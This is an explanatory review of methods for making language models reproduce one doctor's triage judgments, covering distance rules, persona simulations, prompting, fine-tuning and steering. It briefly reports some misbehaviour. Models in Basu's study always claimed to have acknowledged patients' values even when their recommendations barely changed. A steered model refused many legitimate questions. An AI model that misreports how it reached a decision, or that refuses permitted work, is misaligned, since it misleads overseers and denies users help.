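This rule doesn't weigh considerations as Dr Rao's does. Every attribute counts equally, so the rule can't record that a person values care far more than authority. (If the squared difference on care counted double, the other response would win.) Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. A response can also lose by scoring too high on something the person values. If care is the only attribute and its target is 0.5, a response scoring 0.5 beats one scoring 0.9.

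The tests used two existing datasets. One contains chatbot replies to moral questions from Reddit. Crowd workers had labelled these replies for six values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The other contains pairs of chatbot responses with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each target, the correct answer was the response whose human labels were closest to it. The table compares the method with simply describing the target in the prompt, averaged over 60 targets for the moral questions and 50 for the rated responses.

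| Dataset | Size of model | Target described in the prompt | Scores plus distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 3 billion weights | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | 70 billion weights | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Rated responses | 3 billion weights | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Rated responses | 70 billion weights | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Models with no target averaged about 50% on the rated responses, the same as guessing, because they chose the same responses whatever the target was.

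Prompting did worst on complicated profiles. In tests with smaller models, its accuracy on the rated responses fell to chance when the target covered all five attributes, while the distance rule stayed above chance. Prompted models also had trouble with low target values, because they tend to prefer caring and helpful responses whatever the target. The distance rule was about equally accurate for high and low targets. Solved examples did not help the prompted models choose, but scored examples made the scoring method 0.4 to 1.9 points more accurate.

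The comparison gives the external rule an advantage, however, because the benchmark defines the correct answer with the same distance formula that the method uses, while a prompted model has only a description in words. The results suggest that language models are better at scoring responses than at applying a profile with several attributes. They don't show that any real person chooses by distance, and the targets did not come from real people.

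The method is also slow. The extended version of *Steerable Pluralism* reports 131 seconds per moral question on the smallest model, compared with about 8 seconds for prompting. But the scores don't depend on whose judgment is being followed, so a hospital could score each pair of patients once and then apply any doctor's rule to those scores.

### When the model sets the weights too

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, kept the explicit formula but let the language model fill it in. The model lists the relevant attributes, rates each option on them, assigns the weights, discards the minor ones and adds up the rest. They tested this on 200 triage cases, which they had expanded from the 62 scenarios by Hu and colleagues. As before, the model had to show a high or low level of one attribute, such as fairness. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

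| Method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 88.0% | 22.0% |
| Reasoning before answering | 87.0% | 47.0% |
| Majority of three reasoned answers | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% |

Nearly all the improvement was on low targets, where the model had to choose against its default tendency. This supports the case for an explicit formula, although the benefit varied by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionFlow did better than the majority vote on low targets but worse on high ones, and their averages were almost identical.

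In DecisionFlow, the model sets the weights by interpreting an instruction such as "low fairness", so they are not any particular person's weights. The model also makes the final selection. In one case it calculated 1.26 for the first strategy and 1.17 for the second, then chose the second. A few lines of code that pick the higher score would have avoided that mistake.

### Trials with military medics

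DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded both studies through a programme called In the Moment. The programme investigates whether medics would delegate triage decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. According to DARPA (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the decision-makers and a third company, CACI, would run the evaluation. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* confirms that its triage system used the scoring method and the distance rule.

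The early results were weak. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics did not place significantly more trust in decision-makers whose priorities were closer to their own. The researchers had asked only about 12 questions per attribute, while their preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 per scenario. (Dr Rao's 40 rulings fall within that range, but they were not designed to reveal her priorities.) In a later study, having similar priorities predicted trust for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, preserving quality of life. It predicted trust for both once the researchers changed how they calculated the profiles, but they made that change after seeing the first results, so the finding needed a new test.

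*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports a test with 64 military medical staff. The test measured four attributes, including how far a person favours patients from their own unit and how far they put their own safety first. Each participant then judged decisions by an AI set to the available profile closest to theirs, one set to the most distant profile, and one with no profile. Participants trusted an AI more when its profile was closer to theirs, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so closeness explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between the closest AI and the one with no profile, they picked the closest 85% of the time, which equals the goal Kitware gives for the programme's second phase.

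These results measure trust rather than how closely the AI follows a particular person's judgment. McVay and colleagues found that the AI could match real participants' profiles on all four attributes significantly better than an AI with no profile. But two decision-makers with similar profiles can disagree about a particular patient, and the study does not report how often the AI chose the patient a given medic would have chosen. People may also respond differently when they know they are delegating to software. Participants in the earlier studies did not know whether the decision-maker was an AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a British trial of the same approach in which participants found out only afterwards.

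### Small models of one person's moral choices

Dr Rao's rule is easy to fit because someone has already turned each case into a few numbers. Deng, Wang and colleagues tried to predict individuals' choices directly from written dilemmas in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* Two hundred people each answered 300 yes-or-no questions, most of them everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers trained BERT, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots, on the answers of 120 participants. They then trained a separate copy for each person on about 200 of that person's answers, mixed with some of the group's.

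These personal models, or "proxy agents", predicted 63.4% of a person's other answers, compared with 60.2% for the group model. Two hundred answers is a lot to ask of someone for a gain of about three percentage points. The gain came from the dilemmas that divided participants most, and the group model did slightly better on the others. A proxy for Dr Rao might likewise help mainly in cases where doctors disagree.

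Deng and colleagues also built a more readable version by breaking each dilemma into named concepts and fitting weights on those concepts to each person's answers. Participants fell into two main groups, one that gave most weight to loyalty and another that focused on who was responsible. The 63.4% figure is for the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much accuracy would be lost by using the readable version.

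The proxies could also find dilemmas on which two particular people were likely to disagree, and those people did disagree on them more often than on randomly selected ones. A hospital could use this technique to choose the most informative cases to put to Dr Rao. The researchers warn that someone could also use it to manipulate people by controlling which questions they see.

### Missing attributes and wrong scores

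An explicit rule uses only the attributes somebody thought to list. If the notes mention that patient A has always refused ventilation, Dr Rao's rule will ignore this and may give him a bed he does not want. A language model deciding from the full notes could take the refusal into account.

The rule may also combine the attributes too simply. Adding 0.5 per dependant gives a fifth child the same weight as a first, and a disabled partner the same weight as a toddler. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who usually tries to save the most lives but turns to the most critical patients once enough others are safe. When they summarised each attribute as a single number, even AI decisions designed to match a profile perfectly tended to score only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. They switched to distributions that record how a person's choices vary. The hospital could add more terms to Dr Rao's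 rule, but it would have to estimate a weight for each one from the same 40 rulings.

Taking the choice away from the language model also moves its errors into the scores. In the tests by Adams and colleagues, the distance rule was correct by definition, so every mistake came from the scoring or from unreliable human labels. With the largest model, the rule still chose the wrong response to 41% of the moral questions. Three people checked 80 of DecisionFlow's cases and found that scoring and filtering was the least accurate step.

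Small errors can change close decisions. If A's survival advantage is 0.10 and the model misses B's only child, Dr Rao's score rises from −0.20 to 0.30 and the bed goes to A. Errors can also introduce bias. Age has a weight of 0, but if the model underestimates how well older patients recover, age will still affect the score through the survival figures.

Supporters reply that people can inspect and correct both the scores and the rule, since the record of a decision consists of a few scores and weights. A nurse can check the number of dependants against the notes, and an established clinical formula could supply the survival figures. If Dr Rao objects to a decision, she can find out whether a score or weight was wrong or a consideration was missing, and the hospital can fix that part without retraining anything. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* makes a similar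 case for dividing decisions into stages.

This reply is more convincing for wrong scores than for missing attributes, because the record would show a miscounted child but not a refusal of ventilation. People may also be less inclined to check decisions they agree with. In a pilot study with 263 civilians, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues found that explanations affected trust most when the AI had made the same choice as the participant (*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025).

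The hospital can use Dr Rao's past rulings to look for attributes missing from the fitted rule. If the rule gives a low probability to several of her actual choices, the hospital can reread those cases for something they have in common. A language model could suggest possible attributes from the notes, and Dr Rao could say which, if any, influenced her.

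## Which method comes closest to the person's own answers

It is unclear whether training adds anything once a strong model's prompt includes enough about a person. Supporters of prompting think such a model still lacks information, so a better interview should help more than further training. Supporters of fine-tuning reply that a model can have a great deal of information about someone and still mispredict how people like that answer a particular question.

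Park and colleagues test both views on the same people. Their original simulations used GPT-4o. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and adds a smaller model they fine-tuned.

### Interviews, surveys and a retest

The 1,052 participants each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed a script from an earlier research project and came up with its own follow-up questions. The script begins with the person's life story and moves on to topics such as race and policing. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

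The researchers put different parts of this material in the prompt and asked the model to answer as the person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview script. Even so, people had stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, and had given some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work.

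The table gives each predictor's accuracy on the 150 survey questions and the share of the gap it closes, again with the most common answer as the baseline.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview | 69.4% | 50% |
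| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with interview and survey answers | 69.0% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned, with demographics | 62.2% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Decision trees with other survey answers and demographics | 72.6% | 66% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column separates the methods better than raw accuracy does, because just predicting the popular answer earns no credit there. Opus with demographics is only 15 points less accurate than the best model, but it closes 5% of the gap, compared with 79% for the best model.

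Information about the person made more difference than fine-tuning. Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 62.2% when fine-tuned on demographics alone and 69.0% when given the interview and survey answers without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped far more when combined with those answers, adding 6.2 points.

The researchers registered their core analyses in advance but added the combined prompt and the fine-tuned models later. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it.

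### What the fine-tuned model learned from

The 75.2% came from a model trained on about 840 other people's answers to the test questions. The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The target person's own material appeared only in the prompt. This is the shared design. The study has no private adapters, so its result doesn't show that training on one person's data works. To reproduce it for Dr Rao, the hospital would have to interview hundreds of other doctors and have them rule on the same cases.

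The decision trees, an ordinary statistical method with no language model, also depended on other people's answers. The researchers fitted a separate set of trees for each survey question. With 25 people's answers to a question, the trees were 57.6% accurate, worse than always giving the most common answer. They needed about 200 to match Opus when it was given an interview. They also made poor use of the interviews, scoring 61.6% when given only a numerical summary of each transcript. Opus was given nobody's answers to the target questions, so prompting is the only one of these methods that would work on a question nobody has been asked before.

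Some of Qwen's improvement from training may have come from learning how people use answer scales. Its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 65.8% on questions with ordered answers, such as degrees of agreement, and from 82.5% to 86.1% on questions with two possible answers, which are more like Dr Rao's choices. The comparison is only suggestive, because Qwen had less room to improve on the two-answer questions, where participants matched their own earlier answers 88.4% of the time.

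The study did not include a fine-tuned Opus, so it doesn't show how much training would improve the strongest models. The personality questionnaire gives some reason to think the improvement might be small. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the simulated ones. Training raised Qwen's correlation from 0.71 to 0.84, but Opus reached 0.86 from the prompt alone. On the survey, however, the trained Qwen beat Opus by about 2.5 points despite being much smaller.

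Better models may not close the rest of the gap on their own. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus raised survey accuracy by about four points, but the gain was almost the same with the demographic prompt as with the combined one. The newer model seems better at guessing what people say in general, but only a little better at using the details of a particular person's life.

More of the same information may not close the gap either. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary of the whole interview scored 68.7%. Taking a majority vote over several runs would hardly help, because Opus gave the same answer 95% of the time when the researchers ran the combined prompt twice. Adding a different kind of material did help. Interviews and survey answers together beat either alone, because interviews were better for predicting facts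 about people's lives and survey answers were better for predicting attitudes.

The largest remaining errors were also on attitudes. With the combined prompt, Opus predicted 81% of facts and behaviours, close to the participants' own consistency of 85%. On social and moral attitudes it predicted 69%, while the participants' own consistency was 79%. A doctor's rulings are probably more like moral attitudes than like facts about where she grew up, so the overall figure may overstate how well the method would work for her.

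### Choices with money at stake

Richer profiles did not improve predictions in the economic games. In one, a participant decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In another, one player can send money to a second, the amount is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants played both roles. The other two games tested whether people would contribute to a shared pot and whether they would cooperate with a partner. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error of the predictions.

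| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 0.27 |
| Opus 5.5 with interview | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned, with demographics | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned, with interview and survey answers | 0.24 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

The fine-tuned models seem to do better, but the one that used demographics gave every participant the same answer in each game. A model can therefore reach an error of 0.25 without telling participants apart. The model that used interview and survey answers had an error only 0.01 lower, and it also gave nearly everyone the same answer.

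Within each game, the profiles helped slightly to predict who would be more generous. The correlation between simulated and real choices averaged 0.11 for Opus with the combined prompt and 0.04 with demographics. The correlation between participants' own choices two weeks apart was 0.44.

Part of the problem was that Opus stayed close to its default. Without a profile, it sent half of its money in the game where the amount triples. With an interview and survey answers, it sent 52% on average, while real participants sent 68%. Profiles also did little to move models off their defaults in the Supreme Court study, where most predictions of dissents remained wrong.

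Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. They propose adding a measure in which people divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others. That seems a sensible next step, because the simulations had no data on how a person had played any other game. In the kidney study, a small network given 20 past choices of the same kind predicted the rest fairly well. For predicting a doctor's decisions, an hour of sample cases might well be more useful than an hour-long interview about her life.

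### Resembling the person or the type

A simulation can score well by imitating a typical member of the person's group. To check for this, the researchers compared each simulation with the answers Opus gave when it knew nothing about the person. The demographic version matched those generic answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. The version with an interview and survey answers matched the person more often (73%) than the generic answers (64%).

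In a harder test, they then compared how often the simulations agreed with the person and how often they agreed with a prediction based on that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. With only an interview or only survey answers, the simulations still agreed slightly more with the demographic prediction (72%) than with the person (69%). With both in the prompt, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic prediction 69%. When these simulations departed from the demographic prediction, they matched the person's own answer 64% of the time.

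Even the best prompted simulations still stereotyped people somewhat. At the retest, participants' own answers matched the predictions based on their demographics only 60% of the time, so the simulations were more typical of the participants' groups than the participants themselves were. The hospital could check for this by comparing its model's rulings with Dr Rao's and with those of a model told only that she is an intensive-care doctor.

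### Studies where the method made little difference

In another large dataset, training did not improve the models' predictions. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. They held back the answers to 16 classic experiments on judgment and a study of whether people would buy 40 products at various prices, then had models predict those answers from each person's other responses.

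Eleven combinations of prompt and model scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Some prompts contained a person's full answers as plain text or structured data, some contained a summary, and others told the model to reason first. GPT-4.1 mini scored 71.7% with a plain-text prompt and 69.6% after fine-tuning on 500 people. Random guessing scored 59.2%, and the participants agreed with their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time.

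This is weak evidence against fine-tuning, because Toubia and colleagues describe the training as light and preliminary. The scores also include partial credit for near misses, and there is no score for a model without a profile, so it is hard to tell how much any version's accuracy came from information about the individual. It may have been very little, since full profiles of people from this same dataset added only 0.014 in the study by Peng and colleagues.

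In two *Twin-2K-500* tasks, the simulations chose the option with the best odds more often than the participants did. One offered a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it, against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their simulations did. In the other task, the simulations always chose the strategy with the best odds, while about 30% of people did. If Dr Rao sometimes departs from whatever saves the most lives on average, a model with this bias would tend to miss those rulings.

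Profiles improved predictions much more in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, which used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They gave three open-weight models up to 766 of a person's answers and had them predict 183 others, for each of 500 people. With an empty profile, Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 65% to 66% on a measure that gives partial credit. With all the profile answers in its prompt, it scored 76.2%. The best result from any model was 78.8%.

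When the profile included all the information, raw questions and answers beat a written summary for every model, by up to 9.8 points. Summaries lose detail, as when one woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for getting annoyed when others take up her attention, and her summary said only that she does not get annoyed. This is a reason for Dr Rao to keep the 40 rulings even after somebody has turned them into a paragraph.

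Extra information helped most on questions where the model's guess without a profile was usually wrong. Going from basic demographics to the full record added 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and 2.2 on the easiest. But most questions were about topics such as work, housing and migration, and fewer than 4% were about attitudes, values or personality. The study did not test fine-tuning. It also had no retest, so we cannot tell how close 78.8% comes to people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

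### Steering and prompting with the same evidence

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test of steering. It compares a prompted model with a steering system, both built on Llama 3 8B and given the same survey answers. The steering system condenses a person's answers into 32 numbers, which a small network turns into a steering vector for that person. The researchers trained the system on other people's answers, then tested it on 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, using about 130 answers from each to predict the rest.

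Steering was 2.6 points more accurate than prompting overall, but the two were about equally accurate on the questions that divided people most. To test how much accuracy depended on having the right person's answers, the researchers swapped in a different respondent's. The effect was the same for both methods, so steering's 2.6-point lead probably reflects what the system had learned about respondents in general. In a separate dataset of 858 Americans' opinions on subjects such as medicine and risk, the two methods had about the same overall accuracy, although steering gained twice as much from having the right person's answers. Steering had a large lead, of nearly ten points, only on invented people with invented tastes in food.

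These results suggest that steering can do about as well as prompting on a small model. Xu and colleagues did not test private adapters, so the results do not show how steering compares with them. Du and colleagues compared prompting, private adapters and steering on the same users, but the tasks involved headlines, abstracts and web functions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also includes fine-tuning, but does not check the methods against a real person's answers.

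### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would run every method on the same people with the same amount of data. Suppose 200 intensive-care doctors each decided 120 cases like Dr Rao's. Researchers would use 40 of each doctor's rulings to produce a written profile, a prompt containing the rulings, a private adapter, a steering vector and a fitted formula. They would keep the other 80 for testing, and the doctors would decide those 80 cases again two weeks later. All the language-model methods would need to use the same open-weight model, since otherwise a difference between models could be mistaken for a difference between methods. Researchers could also run the prompting tests on a stronger closed model, to see whether greater ability makes up for the lack of training on the doctor's rulings.

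The data budget has to include the doctors' time. If one method gets a two-hour interview, the others should get as many extra rulings as a doctor can make in two hours. The budget also has to include other people's data. A shared model trained on 160 of the doctors and tested on the other 40 would be a useful addition, but it would learn from 6,400 rulings that a private adapter lacks. Every method should also learn from the same cases, because the choice of cases affects the results. Xu and colleagues kept 94% of the benefit of a full record with only 6% of the questionnaire by picking each question according to the answers so far.

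Each method would be scored on how much of the gap it closes between how well the doctors' most common choice predicts one doctor's answers and how well she reproduces them herself on a retest. Cases where she departs from the majority would be scored separately. If private adapters beat prompts containing the same 40 rulings, that would justify training on one person's data. If only the shared model beat those prompts, the improvement would be largely due to her colleagues' rulings. If the fitted formula did best, as the small network did in the kidney study, the hospital would have little reason to let a language model make the choice.

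## How precisely each method can be adjusted

Even a model that matches most of Dr Rao's rulings is of limited use if nobody can correct it. Suppose her profile tells the model to give up as many as ten percentage points of survival to favour a patient with young children, and she then decides that five would be enough. To make the change precisely, the hospital needs a method that passes four tests:

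- A small change in the profile makes a proportionate difference to the decisions.
- The hospital can set several considerations at once, and changing one leaves the others alone.
- Undoing a change brings back the earlier decisions.
- The model stays as competent as it was.

The hospital can run these tests without asking Dr Rao for more rulings. It would invent pairs of patients who differ only in dependants and in how much the bed would improve their chance of survival. It would then widen the survival gap one point at a time and note where the model stops choosing the parent. When the threshold in the profile changes from ten points to five, the model's switching point should change by the same amount. Because the model can answer thousands of invented cases, this locates the switching point more exactly than forty rulings could.

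### Telling the model how much

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, measured something very like a switching point. They asked models whether patients in 1,248 written cases needed emergency care. The prompt stated a cost ratio *R*, meaning how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, sending the patient is the better choice when

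*p* × *R* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a ratio of 10 lowers it to about 9%. The researchers asked each model to estimate *p* in separate queries. Comparing these estimates with the model's recommendations showed which ratio it was actually applying.

GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested ratio closely across most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio when they did little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 0.1 and 100. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models' defaults differed widely.

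This is good evidence for putting "up to ten points" in Dr Rao's profile instead of "some weight", and for checking the switching point on the model the hospital uses. But the experiment varied only one trade-off, and her profile contains several.

People usually don't state their values exactly. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, each with either no stated preference or one of twelve statements by the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option". Each model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. Basu had specified beforehand whether eight of the statements should make treatment more or less aggressive.

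| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

The average shifts were 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (One passage in the paper gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its figures.) Yet every model always reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values. A model's statement that it has considered Dr Rao's priorities is therefore poor evidence that they changed its decision.

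The defaults also affected how far a model could move. Claude and Gemini, which started near the cautious end, shifted by two points when the patient would accept higher risks and by half a point when the patient wanted safety. GPT-5.2, which started higher, shifted by half a point when the patient would accept higher risks and by one and a half points when the patient wanted safety.

It is hard to tell whether these shifts were too small. Yamin and colleagues could calculate the correct threshold for each ratio, but nobody had established how much a wish for safety should change the treatment of chest discomfort. The models also rated their own recommendations, and there were only two cases.

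Basu then tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. Making the model score each treatment against several criteria and making it state its default leanings first each raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, and the average shift from 0.67 to 0.92 points. Asking what it would recommend to someone with the opposite values and giving it examples of how values should alter treatment each increased the average shift by the same amount, but not the number in the expected direction. Making the model list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift. The sixth change added a second query to criticise the recommendation, but the experiment never used the criticism to revise the recommendation, so it could not have helped. None of these effects was statistically significant.

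Rewording a prompt can sometimes produce finer gradations. *Profile-LLM* (2025) refined prompts step by step to make a model express more of a personality trait. Openness, extraversion and neuroticism rose steadily, while agreeableness and conscientiousness rose quickly and then levelled off.

### A dial for words

An operator who can see a model's output scores can strengthen a profile without rewording it. Before a model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives each one a score. The operator runs the model with the profile and again without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

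New score = score with profile + *k* × (score with profile − score without profile)

Suppose the bed would raise patient A's chance of survival by 30 points and patient B's by 24, and B has two small children. Dr Rao would choose B. Without her profile, the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. Adding the profile changes the scores to 1.6 and 1.4, which narrows the gap but still leaves A ahead.

| *k* | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of B |
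|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (no profile) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 0 (ordinary prompt) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 45% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 80% |

In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tested this method by asking 15 people to rate how well film descriptions suited a stated taste. In one case, the model described the science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who likes comedies. People found the descriptions more personal at higher values of *k*, with a correlation of 0.67.

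Setting *k* to −1 removes the profile's influence exactly. Lower values do not produce the opposite profile. When the researchers told the model that the user was weak in science and set *k* to −3, it did not start writing for an expert, since someone who is not weak in science is not necessarily an expert. Text also tended to break down when *k* went beyond about 4 in either direction.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, applied the same formula to system prompts, with a standard "helpful assistant" prompt in place of no profile. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5 14B:

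| *k* | Obeys format instructions | Maths accuracy when told to act as a weak student | Maths accuracy when told to act as a strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 68.0% | 31.5% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 11.0% | 75.5% |

An ordinary prompt could hardly make the model act like a weak student. Setting *k* to 1 changed that with little downside, but at *k* = 2 the model became worse at tasks it was supposed to do well. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with *k* between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still ignores the prompt.

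Raising *k* amplifies every effect of the profile, including unwanted ones. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only questions in one field, raising *k* to 2 made it refuse more unrelated questions, but also reduced the share of legitimate questions it accepted from 99% to 44%. Acceptance stayed at 97% when they compared the instructions with a prompt describing the behaviour they wanted to suppress, instead of the standard prompt. The hospital could likewise compare Dr Rao's profile with a description of a typical intensive-care doctor. The formula would then amplify what distinguishes her from her colleagues, rather than the effects that any medical prompt has.

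He and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts the influence of each statement in a profile separately, though they show only a few examples. It needs an additional run of the model for every statement, and even the basic version roughly doubles the computation. The hospital would also need a model whose output scores it can access.

### Turning up a steering vector

Activation steering has a numerical strength setting, but the numbers have no fixed meaning and the useful range can be narrow. For the comparison of 50 behaviours mentioned earlier, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built a vector for each behaviour from contrasting prompts and added it at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how clearly they showed the behaviour.

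| Behaviours | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply facts. For example, sounding like Marie Curie requires facts about radium, while sounding anxious requires no particular facts. If they are right, a vector for concern about dependants is more likely to work than a vector for "Dr Rao", about whom the model has no information.

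Steering made the model's answers much worse than prompting did. Relevance to the question averaged 44 with steering and roughly 80 with prompting, while coherence averaged 49 and 88. Relevance and coherence fell steadily as the researchers raised the steering strength. Expression of the behaviour rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. This is likely because a small vector shifts the activations but leaves the rest of their information usable, while a large one overwhelms that information, including the question, until the text is too garbled to express even the intended trait.

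These results come from one small model and one layer, and other behaviours might be easier to steer at other layers. The AI judge may have scored caricatures higher than subtle portrayals. The averages for relevance and coherence cover all trials, which may include steering strengths that nobody would use in practice.

A broader comparison from October 2026 suggests that steering does less damage, but still doesn't show that it works better than the other methods. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's improved steering method, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The table shows how the two-billion-weight model's scores differed from those of the unmodified model when each method made it express a concept. An AI judge scored each measure from 0 to 2.

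| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Adapter (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Adapters and the best steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but their answers strayed further from the question. On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had greater side effects overall across eleven measures, which included knowledge, mathematics and safety. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. The concepts were not values or people's priorities, and both models are small and old, so the exact figures may not carry over to Dr Rao.

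Adjusting the steering strength is more useful after calibration. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer towards a described trait, measured the trait at several strengths, and fitted a curve to the results. They then used the curve to find the strength needed for a chosen score, such as 60 out of 100 for sycophancy. On new questions, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave averages of 13, 37, 56 and 81 on one model. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was about 5 to 6 points. But only 14 to 22 of the 28 requested levels could be reached, depending on the model.

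The hospital could calibrate a vector for dependants in the same way, using the switching point in place of the sycophancy score. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) provides some evidence that steering can move such trade-offs. Its vectors shifted the balance between pairs of values in both directions on a small Qwen model, although the output became less coherent at higher strengths. The effect on the balance between honesty and wellbeing was small, and some random vectors also caused large changes. The hospital should therefore test a few random vectors before concluding that its vector represents dependants.

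### Changing one consideration and not the others

Asking a model for one change often changes something else too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are changes nobody requested. Suppose Dr Rao wants the model to give five more points for dependants. If it adds only three and also starts giving younger patients two points, the two-point shortfall is miscalibration and the points for youth are a side effect.

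The researchers asked models to rewrite texts and measured properties such as reading difficulty and formality with fixed formulas. Larger models were better calibrated but still had large side effects. Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 0.54 when a request went against a usual pattern, such as asking for text that was harder to read but less formal, and 0.40 when the request followed one. More detailed prompts improved calibration but did not solve the side effects. In a simpler test with two properties, further training reduced a smaller model's average error from 0.30 to 0.12. The training nearly eliminated the extra side effects of requests that went against the pattern, but it did not reduce side effects overall.

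Rewriting is a different task from choosing a patient, but Dr Rao's cases contain similar correlations. Parents of small children tend to be young, so a model told to give more weight to dependants may also begin to favour younger patients. Testing the model on pairs of invented patients who differ only in age would show whether it does.

Few-shot examples provide no setting for adjusting the switching point directly. To move it from ten to five, the hospital would need rulings on cases where the survival gap lies between those figures, and the model would have to infer the new switching point correctly from them. The kidney study gives little reason to expect that it would.

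An operator can adjust an adapter's overall strength by multiplying its correction *BA* by any number. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats adapters, other weight changes and steering vectors as one family with a shared strength factor. But adjusting the adapter's strength scales everything it learned from Dr Rao, and she wants to change only one part.

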